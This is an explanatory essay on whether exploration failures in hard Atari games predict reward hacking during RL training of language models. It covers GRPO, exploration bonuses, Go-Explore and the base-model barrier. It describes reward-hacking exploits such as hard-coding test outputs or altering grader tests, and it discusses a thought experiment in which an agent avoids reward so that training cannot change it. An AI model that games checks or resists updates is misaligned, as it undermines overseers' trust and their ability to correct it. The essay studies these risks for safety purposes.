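# Does Evidence from Hard Atari Games Apply to Reinforcement Learning on Pretrained Language Models?

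## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring actions more frequent. In the 2010s, researchers tested the method on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using neural networks that started *tabula rasa*, meaning from random weights with no earlier training. The networks learned to play many of the games well, but for years they failed on games where reward is rare, because random moves almost never earned any. Developers now apply closely related methods to language models, which have already learned from an enormous body of text.

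Whether the failure seen in hard Atari games carries over to language models matters for safety as well as performance. If it does, training will tend to miss unusual ways of earning reward, including ways to cheat a faulty scoring rule. Otherwise, a developer who leaves a loophole in the scoring should expect the model to find it.

### How a policy-gradient method learns

A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one after another. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses *policy gradient* methods. The current policy produces a batch of *rollouts*, which are complete attempts such as a played game or a finished answer, and a scoring rule gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the policy's average reward, to get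 the rollout's *advantage*. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The process then repeats with a new batch from the adjusted policy.

The classic version, REINFORCE, fits on a line. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in full; for a prompt x and a response y the update comes to

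θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, R for the reward and b for the baseline. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make response y more probable. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the update gives every token in a good answer the same weight, whether or not that token helped make the answer good.

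Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each question it samples a group of responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If only the first of four answers to a question is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable.

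Now let all four be wrong. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the network learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is zero too, which is why the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero.)

GRPO gives a correct answer more weight when few other answers in its group are correct. The *DeepSeekMath* training run sampled 64 answers per question, and a single correct answer in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which lowers that advantage to 0.98. Lambert considers this a possible drawback, since the model may learn the most from questions with only a few correct answers.

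### Why training cannot directly reinforce what it never samples

The update uses rewards only from rollouts that the policy sampled. In a toy case, the policy picks one whole response from a fixed list and keeps a separate adjustable score for each, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. When it samples a response with advantage A, the update changes the score of every *other* response j by an amount proportional to −A π(j), where π(j) is that response's probability. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so these changes cancel for any response that the policy did not sample. That response's score stays the same, however large its reward would have been. Its probability can still change as other scores change, but that change doesn't depend on its reward.

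In a real network the responses share weights, so training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. A behaviour can therefore become more common before the model has ever sampled it. This is the one real exception, and much depends on how far this effect extends.

Whether a behaviour is ever sampled also depends on how many samples are drawn. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that softmax gives every permitted response a nonzero probability, but many correct responses are so improbable that they will never be sampled in practice. If a behaviour has probability s per sample, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in ten thousand, a group of 64 samples has about a 0.6% chance of containing the behaviour.

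If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample and earns reward on only one question, 64 samples of that question are very unlikely to find it. But if it earns reward on every question, every sample in the training run is a chance to find it. The *DeepSeekMath* data held about 144,000 questions, so a single pass at 64 samples each would produce about 9 million rollouts, and the behaviour would appear about nine times. Many ways of cheating a scoring program work across questions like this, which complicates the comparison with a single hard game.

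One lucky sample may not be enough, either. GRPO inherits a limit from an earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Within one batch, it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by a set fraction, say 20%, since sampling. A token that starts at one in a thousand gets to roughly 1.2 in a thousand before reinforcement stops. Lambert notes that this limit can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. Some later variants loosen the limit, and runs that take a single step per batch never trigger it.

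### Text as a decision problem, and what pretraining supplies

In a video game, the state is the picture on the screen, an action is a joystick move, and the game's rules determine the next state. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and the next state is simply the old one with that token added to the end. Reward usually comes once, after the last token. Lambert also describes a coarser view that treats the whole response as one action, so the episode is a single step long. When the model works as an agent, running commands and reading their output, the episode lasts many turns and the next state also depends on the outside world.

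Reward at the end is typically *sparse*, meaning the model receives it only for complete success. *Dense* reward credits progress along the way. Learning from sparse reward would be hopeless starting from random weights, because such a network spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it would write one particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also notes that uniform sampling over tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but not within any feasible budget.

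Pretraining changes that number. It trains the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and a network that does this well puts most of its probability on continuations that a person might have written. The *base model*, meaning the language model before the reinforcement learning under study, therefore already solves some of the problems, and reinforcement learning has successes to amplify. *Coverage* is how much probability the starting policy gives to the high-reward behaviour.

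Some minimum of it seems necessary. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, this kind of training for reasoning became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Wu and colleagues doubt that it could draw advanced reasoning out of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

Pretraining also gives the model abilities that training for reward can damage, so developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty discourages behaviour that the starting model was unlikely to produce. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have stopped using it.

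Most of the language-model evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and gives the reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The program compares the final number with the known one for mathematics and runs tests for code.

### Reward hacking

Lambert's coding example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. A correct program passes, but so does one that hard-codes those three outputs, and both receive the same reward in training.

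The second program is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. An *exploit* is one specific way to do this, such as using this lookup table or altering the tests when the model has access to them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward measures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. The paper proves that if every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, every pair is hackable except in the trivial cases where the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

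So in principle an exploit nearly always exists. The definition deliberately leaves out how training moves through the space of policies. Exploration matters because a bad policy with a high proxy reward does harm only if training reaches it.

Some exploits are easy for an agent to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The items give reward immediately, so an agent that collects a few by accident can learn to collect more. Skalse and colleagues also mention many cases in which agents playing Atari games hacked a reward model, a network that learns to predict the score people would give. Evidently, poor exploration in some Atari games did not prevent reward hacking in others.

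### The argument from Atari

With these pieces the inference can be set out as numbered premises and a conclusion.

1. *Undirected exploration*, which tries new things only through the randomness of the policy's own sampling, misses high-reward behaviour that is rare under the policy. The hard Atari games are the evidence.
2. Reinforcement learning on language models also explores by sampling from the policy.
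3. Some exploits are behaviours that the base model rarely produces.
4. Therefore this training will miss those exploits.

The claim about sampling is fairly safe. Yue and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods as learning only from samples the current model generates. The standard recipes also include no *directed exploration*, meaning an added mechanism such as a bonus for new states or a memory of promising ones.

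The argument requires "rare" to mean roughly the same thing in both settings, and it may not. For a network with random weights, almost every long, purposeful sequence of actions is rare. But a network trained on a large share of the world's writing about programming, including complaints about people who write code to fit the tests, may produce the lookup table above with a probability of one in a thousand. The argument holds for exploits that stay improbable under the base model, but whether those are the exploits that matter is an empirical question.

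Two samples from a language model can also differ in their whole plan, because an early sentence such as "try induction" shapes everything after it, whereas random joystick moves mostly produce jitter around the same spot. Variation between entire strategies or hypotheses, as opposed to noise on single actions, is called *structured exploration*. A pretrained model gets some of it from ordinary sampling alone.

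The policy also changes during training, so a behaviour that was out of reach on the first day may be close to what the model does a week later. But training can narrow what the model tries. Yue and colleagues found that it mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

People also cite Atari for the opposite lesson. Yue and colleagues open their paper with Atari and Go as the standard examples of agents that discover new strategies by themselves and surpass human players, and they trace to that success the widespread belief that RLVR lets language models do the same. Both lessons have a basis in fact, but they come from different games, which differ largely in how often early, clumsy play earns any reward. The useful comparison is therefore between a given language-model task and the kind of game it resembles, rather than Atari as a whole.

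### Turner's claim that agents will not explore into seizing their reward

How strongly an agent explores has mattered in arguments about AI risk. A long-standing worry is that a capable agent will come to care about the reward signal itself and take control of whatever produces it, which researchers call wireheading. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is not the default outcome.

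He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He claimed that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and as their main aim. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin learns habits of finding and lifting trash, but the process doesn't require it to want reward.

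Turner discussed exploration in response to the objection that convergence theorems guarantee certain algorithms will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, even if that policy is wireheading. He replied that the guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents will not explore like that, and they will not try seizing their reward either. He compared this to a person who never becomes addicted to a drug because they never take it. He did take seriously the case of an agent that hits the reward button by accident early in training, and he advised keeping the button out of its reach until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

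Turner's claim is about what agents come to *pursue*, not just whether they find exploits. A model could learn the lookup-table trick as one more habit, like lifting trash, without generally preferring reward to the task. Reports of reward hacking therefore don't refute the claim on their own; they would have to show that a model reliably prefers reward across many situations. Conversely, a model that does pursue reward might go a long time without encountering an exploit.

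Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and that gradient descent will favour the policy that gets more reward. In his view, this does not require unusual exploration, because reward does not match task completion exactly even in ordinary behaviour, unless the designers take extraordinary care. Suppose human raters slightly overrate confident answers. Some answers in every batch will be a little more confident than others, and the update will favour them.

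Turner replied to Christiano with a thought experiment. An agent that has so far earned its reward by getting raspberries now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end that gives a hundred times as much reward. If the agent understands that eating the blueberry would retrain it to want blueberries, it can decline to enter the maze and so prevent that update. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, found it bizarre that such an agent would decline, since an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and should go and get it.

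Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, defended the softer claim that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. In the agent's first experiences, reward and task completion occur together, so it may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. If it ends up mostly wanting to complete the task, and by then understands its own situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where it would get reward without completing the task, much as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

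Lukas Finnveden answered that this works if reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, but much less well if there are small gaps everywhere. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed that this holds if other things are equal, but added that they may not be, because features of the training algorithm can favour one policy even when another earns slightly more reward.

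Christiano seems to have the stronger case about what training will find when the gaps are small. The model samples these gaps constantly, so the difficulty of finding rare reward doesn't apply to them. The Atari argument can apply only to exploits far from ordinary behaviour, such as tampering with the grading program. Byrnes's mechanism covers those exploits, but it differs from the one in the games. The Atari agents missed reward by accident, while Byrnes's agent avoids it on purpose, which requires a good understanding of its own training.

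None of this was specifically about language models. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. That still covers the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. But he had also written that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

One exchange under the essay shows why that gap matters. Wei Dai imagined a curious agent that notices its reward as a number among its inputs and wonders whether to try to increase it. The agent at first decides not to, but a small change to the network would flip that decision and raise the reward, so training should push towards the change. Quintin Pope replied that policy gradients do not take untried actions into account, so if the agent never tries answering yes, there is no gradient towards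 yes. Oliver Sourbut agreed, except for side effects of generalisation. This argument more or less holds for a network with random weights. It is weaker for a language model that reasons in writing before it acts, because "what would the grader accept?" is a short string of ordinary words to which the base model already gives some probability. Once a rollout contains that string, the update can reinforce it like any other text.

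## What the hard Atari games showed about exploration

Most of the evidence that an agent can miss rare reward comes from two adventure games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. In these games, researchers tried exploration bonuses, a human demonstration and a memory of past positions. The results help distinguish failing to find reward from failing to learn from it.

### Why random play earns so little

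In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open locked doors. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, break the route to the key in the first room into five steps: get down a ladder, get down a rope, get down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The player must then go back and open one of two doors to leave. The key earns 100 points and the door 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the first room gives at most 400.

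Random play rarely gets through all five steps, because their small probabilities multiply. Salimans and Chen report that it earns a reward about once every half a million actions. But a common training run lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million actions if each lasts four frames, so random play would reach the key about a hundred times in a run.

The ordinary agents of the time still learned almost nothing. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a *value-based* method. Its network estimates how many points will follow each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It explores by *ε-greedy* choice, taking a random action some small fraction ε of the time. Another was A3C, a policy-gradient method. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports average scores of 0.02 for DQN and 0.06 for A3C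 after 200 million frames. The key is worth 100 points, so an average of 0.06 means A3C took it in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Agents without special exploration methods did better in larger runs. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that they reached up to 2,500 points with as many as 22 billion frames of experience, though none finished the first level. So ordinary agents can get out of the first room. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues that even the early scores were not necessarily a failure of exploration, since a random agent finds the key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room every few million. The early agents must sometimes have sampled the right behaviour without learning to repeat it.

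Pitfall is harder. Ecoffet and colleagues count only 32 positive rewards in its 255 rooms, while many actions lose a few points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that random exploration is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple agents learn to stay put. Ecoffet and colleagues describe agents that stand still or move back and forth near the start. These agents score zero or slightly less, while an average human player scores about 6,460.

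An agent that finds no reward in Montezuma's Revenge has nothing to learn from. In Pitfall, penalties teach the agent to stop exploring because each one makes the actions before it less likely, including the running and jumping a player needs to reach treasure. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) tested an agent that stores paths even when their score is negative, then returns to the new areas they reach and explores from there. Its average score eventually rose above zero.

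### Count-based bonuses

The simplest exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state, and shrinks as that count rises. Plain counts don't work on screen images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same frame twice and nearly every count stays at zero.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which gives every possible frame a probability based on the frames seen so far. If one more sighting would raise a frame's probability from p to p′, its pseudo-count is

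N̂ = p (1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the probability a density model assigns to a frame rises from 2/100 to 3/101 after the model sees it once more, the frame's pseudo-count is 2. A frame the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. The DQN agent's bonus was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so a frame with a pseudo-count of zero earned a bonus of 0.5 and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned about 0.005.

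After 50 million frames, the DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 at 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. This is good evidence that poor exploration had been limiting DQN's performance.

The same kind of bonus helped A3C much less, and it averaged 142.5 points after 200 million frames. Part of the gap came from a setting that ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life. Without that setting, the average rose to 1,127, a third of what DQN had reached with half as many frames. DQN probably did better partly because it keeps past play in a *replay buffer* and trains on it repeatedly, whereas A3C discards each stretch of play after using it once.

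Bellemare and colleagues had also changed DQN's learning rule to give more weight to the rewards that actually followed each action. When they removed this change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent without it, but its performance quickly deteriorated.

The bonus lowered A3C's score on Pitfall from about −9 to −156, presumably because an agent rewarded for moving around also runs into more hazards.

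Bellemare and colleagues also sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. In eight of the games they rated easy, including Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master, ε-greedy exploration finds what they call a "score exploit", a form of reward hacking. These exploits, like the boat's circling for bonus items, are close to what random play does anyway.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues wanted a measure of novelty that took little computation across many copies of a game running in parallel. Their method, *random network distillation* (RND), uses two networks that take the current frame as input. One has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given frame. Training adjusts the other to predict that output on the frames the agent visits. The prediction error is small for familiar frames and large for new ones, and the agent receives it as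 a bonus.

Some earlier bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the *next* frame. An agent with such a bonus can spend its time watching a television that shows static, because static is unpredictable. RND avoids this "noisy TV" problem because its prediction target is deterministic, so more training can reduce the error.

Burda and colleagues added the bonus to PPO, the policy-gradient method from which GRPO descends, and trained most agents for about two billion frames. They also tested PPO alone and PPO with a next-frame bonus. The average final scores were:

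| Game | PPO alone | PPO with next-frame bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

PPO alone earned far more than the 400 points available in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so a policy-gradient agent can learn that room without an exploration aid, given enough play. Adding the RND exploration bonus more than tripled PPO's score. Even an agent trained only on the RND bonus, without the game's reward, consistently found more than half the rooms.

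The next-frame bonus did worse than no bonus on Montezuma's Revenge because of the noisy-TV problem. Researchers often run Atari games with *sticky actions*, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore couldn't predict which room the next frame would show, so it went back and forth between them.

Count-based bonuses can fail in a similar way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small artificial environment with four possible observations and finds that, over a long enough period, an agent receives a larger count-based bonus for keeping a random display running than for inspecting the environment. An exploration bonus is itself a proxy reward, and an agent can collect it without exploring usefully.

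RND also had trouble with plans whose rewards come much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them and give up the quick points from opening easier doors. The RND agent rarely found this strategy. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods.

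### Restarting from a single human demonstration

Salimans and Chen came closest to removing the exploration problem without changing the learning algorithm. They recorded one person playing Montezuma's Revenge for about 15 minutes, with a tool that let the player rewind and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points. They then trained a PPO agent from random weights, but started its episodes at positions taken from the recording.

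At first the agent starts near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score from that position, the algorithm moves the starting position slightly earlier. To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent begins right in front of it and needs a single jump. Later it begins halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. By the end it starts at the beginning of the game and no longer needs the recording.

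The agent trains only to raise the game score, using the same kind of update as any other PPO agent, and never to copy the human's actions. Its final score was 74,500, higher than the demonstration and every earlier published result. It picked up more diamonds than the human had and took advantage of a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

A policy gradient starting from random weights can learn about 12 minutes of precise play in a game where ordinary agents had scored close to zero. It needed a starting position from which success was common. Salimans and Chen show the same effect in a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where any wrong step means starting over. Training time grows exponentially with the length of the cliff if every episode starts at the beginning, but only quadratically if the starting point moves back from the end.

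A value-based agent also benefited from human starting positions. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), a DQN agent that began its games at positions reached by a person learned to fetch the key in the first room but not to avoid monsters. Its training did not include a schedule for moving the starting position back toward the beginning of the game, and Salimans and Chen found such a schedule vital.

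The experiment has limits as evidence about learning. Because of the 20% threshold, the agent always practised on something it could often do, so the result doesn't show that PPO can learn from one success in a million attempts. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 GPUs, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat the run to check its consistency. With sticky actions the average score fell to 10,000, which suggests the agent's skill depended heavily on the game going as expected.

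The method also worked much less well on Pitfall and Gravitar, so good starting positions don't solve every learning problem. Salimans and Chen could not find training settings that got the agent through the whole demonstration, and they suspect that these games are harder to see properly at low resolution. They add that the agent's randomness has to be balanced carefully, because too much makes it commit too many mistakes to finish and too little stops it from discovering anything.

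### Go-Explore and the problem of getting back

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons why agents with novelty bonuses still got stuck. They call the first *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and a novelty bonus draws it halfway through the western one. By chance it then wanders into the eastern maze and explores all of it. The route back to where it stopped in the west no longer earns a bonus, because the agent has already covered it, and the network has probably forgotten the way. As a result, the agent leaves the other half of the western maze unexplored.

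The other problem is *derailment*. To explore beyond a distant position, an agent first has to return to it, but most agents keep taking random actions on the way. The longer and more precise the route, the more likely a random action is to ruin it. If 1% of actions are random, the agent completes a 200-action route without a random action only about 13% of the time.

*Go-Explore* addresses both problems. The algorithm keeps an archive of the positions it has reached. It shrinks each frame to 11 by 8 pixels and treats frames that then look alike as the same position. It picks a position from the archive, restores the game to that point, takes up to 100 random actions and adds any new positions to the archive. This first phase uses no neural network, but it finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames each.

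This phase produces a list of successful action sequences, which would fail if the game included any randomness. A second phase therefore trains a network with Salimans and Chen's method, using the sequences as demonstrations. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one demonstration and in all five attempts with ten at once. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions switched on. The learning algorithm was again PPO, which had reached only 2,497 points in the RND experiment when it had to find the rewards itself.

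*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) extended the method. On Pitfall it scored 6,954 under sticky actions, slightly above the human average, where earlier methods tested under the same conditions had scored nothing. Restoring the game's state is a large advantage that an agent in the real world wouldn't have, so the paper also introduced a version that has to play its way back to each position. Given information about rooms and coordinates, this version reached 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. When exploring after the return, sampling from the trained policy eventually discovered over four times as many new positions as taking random actions did, because the policy had learned skills that were useful throughout the game.

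*Go-Explore* also found a bug in which a particular sequence of actions lets the player stay in the last room of a level indefinitely while 1,000-point gems keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level, 51 had a best-scoring sequence that exploited this bug, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter those sequences out before training the network. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses a more recent search method, reports a newly discovered bug in the same game and adds a special rule to stop its agent from exploiting it. Ordinary agents had never come near the last room, so weak exploration had kept them from both the exploit and the intended reward.

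### How far the bonuses generalise

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge rose while researchers were changing many things at once, including the learning algorithm, the network and the amount of training, so it was unclear how much the exploration bonuses had helped. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested the bonuses under equal conditions. They used the same agent, Rainbow (a value-based successor to DQN), with either ε-greedy exploration, one of four bonuses, or noise added to the network's weights. They trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged the results over five runs.

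On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. RND and two versions of the pseudo-count bonus all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy exploration. RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the six other games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard with sparse reward, the bonuses and ε-greedy exploration showed no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy scored clearly higher. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on some games and lowered them on others by about as much. Only adding noise to the network's weights gave a consistent gain.

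Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether tuning or training length explained the bonuses' poor results. Because researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, the team retuned two of them on five easier games, but the results were much the same. They also extended training to a billion frames, which on the hard games helped only RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

With a better learning algorithm, agents did well on several of the supposedly hard games using plain ε-greedy exploration. This weakens the simple explanation that Atari agents failed because they explored too little and that an exploration bonus fixed the problem. On Pitfall, however, every version of the agent still had an average score below zero after 50 million frames. The clearest cases of failed exploration are therefore limited to a few games, perhaps only Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

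*Never Give Up* (2020) reported the first positive scores on Pitfall without demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the game's state. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors, so the agent soon stops getting rewards for watching static on a screen. Their agent reached meaningful scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Their re-implementation of *Never Give Up* scored nothing in 50 million. In 2025, an agent starting from random weights still needed millions of steps and a purpose-built bonus to begin making progress on this game.

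### Value-based and policy-gradient agents

Much of this record comes from value-based agents, while language-model training mostly uses policy gradients. This difference matters little for the basic failure to find reward. The value-based DQN and the policy-gradient A3C both scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and neither kind of update can reinforce a success that the agent never has. In the starkest case, Ecoffet and colleagues used PPO, another policy-gradient method, to train a simulated robot arm that earned reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. *Go-Explore* found ways to do the task, and a network trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of cases.

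These experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that undirected exploration from random weights fails when the first reward requires a long sequence of precise actions. They don't show that policy gradients can't learn such a sequence once the agent samples it often enough. PPO learned the first room of Montezuma's Revenge by itself and much more of the game from a demonstration.

The kind of agent matters more when successes are rare but not absent. A replay buffer lets a value-based agent train on one lucky game many times. Rainbow also replays surprising moments more often than others, which Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest may have made the exploration bonuses redundant. Their finding may therefore not hold for policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which the RND bonus did help a great deal on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye.

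*Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) tested the role of memory more directly. It added to A2C, a close relative of A3C, a rule that trains the policy to repeat its past successes. Unlike plain A2C, the modified agent quickly learned to take the first key once it had come across it, and that led it to the door. A policy-gradient method that discards its rollouts after each update cannot learn from an old success again, so the rare behaviour must keep occurring until training has made it common.

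## What theory says about rare behaviour and the starting policy

The number of rollouts needed to make a rare success common depends largely on α, the probability that a single rollout from the starting policy contains the rewarded behaviour. An untrained network has some α for reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, and a base model has some α for altering the tests that grade its program, so we can compare the two cases by their α.

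The number of rollouts needed to learn a behaviour grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the behaviour's probability under the starting policy. The first success takes about 1/α rollouts. If training on each success doubles the probability, the next success takes half as many rollouts, the one after that takes a quarter as many, and the total stays below 2/α. If each success raises the probability by only 20%, the total is about 6/α. In both cases, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes ten times as many rollouts. The calculation assumes that the probability doesn't fall between successes, which is often false.

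### Two worked probabilities

An Atari joystick allows 18 actions. Suppose only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward, and an untrained policy picks each action with equal probability. Then α is 18^−20, or about 10^−25. A million attempts would produce about 10^−19 successes on average, or effectively none.

Now suppose that a base model could cheat its grader by writing a particular 50-token string, and that it assigns each token a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones. Then α is 0.8^50, or about 1.4 × 10^−5, and a million rollouts would contain about 14 successes. The exploit is more than twice as long as the joystick sequence but about 10^20 times more probable, because the base model already assigns a high probability to each token.

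The figure of 0.8 has to be a geometric mean, because an ordinary average can hide a very unlikely token. If one of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.001 and the other 49 have 0.816, the ordinary average is still 0.8, but α falls to about 5 × 10^−8. Most of an exploit may be routine code whose tokens each have a probability near 1. The exploit is then rare because of the few tokens that determine whether the model opens the test file or fixes the program.

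Both examples are illustrations, since many different sequences usually succeed and α is the sum of their probabilities. Summing them matters a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Random play earns one reward per half a million actions, so a game of 500 actions would reach the first key about one time in a thousand. That makes the key easier to find than the 50-token exploit. A tiny α explains the agents' failures much better in the later rooms, where a player has to complete many such tasks in a row.

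### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, turned the dependence on α into theorems. They count *reward queries*, meaning the number of responses that the scoring program has to check. For a prompt on which the base model gives the correct response probability α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with a number of queries that grows as

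(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The margin γ measures how clearly the right token stands out from the wrong ones.

A uniform policy over responses of length N, with k options at each step, has α = k^−N, so the number of queries grows as k^N / γ², exponentially in N. With γ = 0.1 and the constants dropped, the formula gives about 7 million queries for the 50-token exploit and about 10^27 for the joystick sequence. Only the gap between these numbers means much, but only the first is within the range of a real training run.

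Accuracy across a set of prompts depends on the *likelihood quantile*. To solve 95% of the prompts, training has to succeed on all but the worst 5%, so the α at the fifth percentile determines how much training is needed. A base model may do well on most prompts and have almost no chance on the rest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, getting the error rate much below what pretraining reached takes exponentially many queries. They call this the base-model barrier. It applies to every algorithm that learns from the base model's samples and a final score, so a better update rule would not remove it.

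They also ran a small experiment with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and in four of these the pretrained model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. They then trained the model with policy gradient on about 4 million rollouts. When only the complete response was rewarded, the probability in those four clusters stayed effectively at zero, while clusters where the correct response was more likely at the start improved. This is expected, because a million such runs would produce, on average, fewer than one success across the four clusters combined.

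The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The model is linear. Training adjusts one set of weights on top of features that never change, whereas real training changes the features too.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. A real grader usually accepts any response that ends in the right answer.
- Some setting of the weights ranks the correct next token above every other by at least the margin γ, as long as the earlier tokens are correct.

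The main analysis also draws its rollouts from a policy that still includes the base model, so the correct response never becomes rarer than it was at the start. Ordinary training instead draws them from the current policy as it changes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find similar behaviour in that case, with slower learning, but the guarantee still holds only if the correct response keeps a probability of at least α throughout.

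### How intermediate feedback removes the exponential

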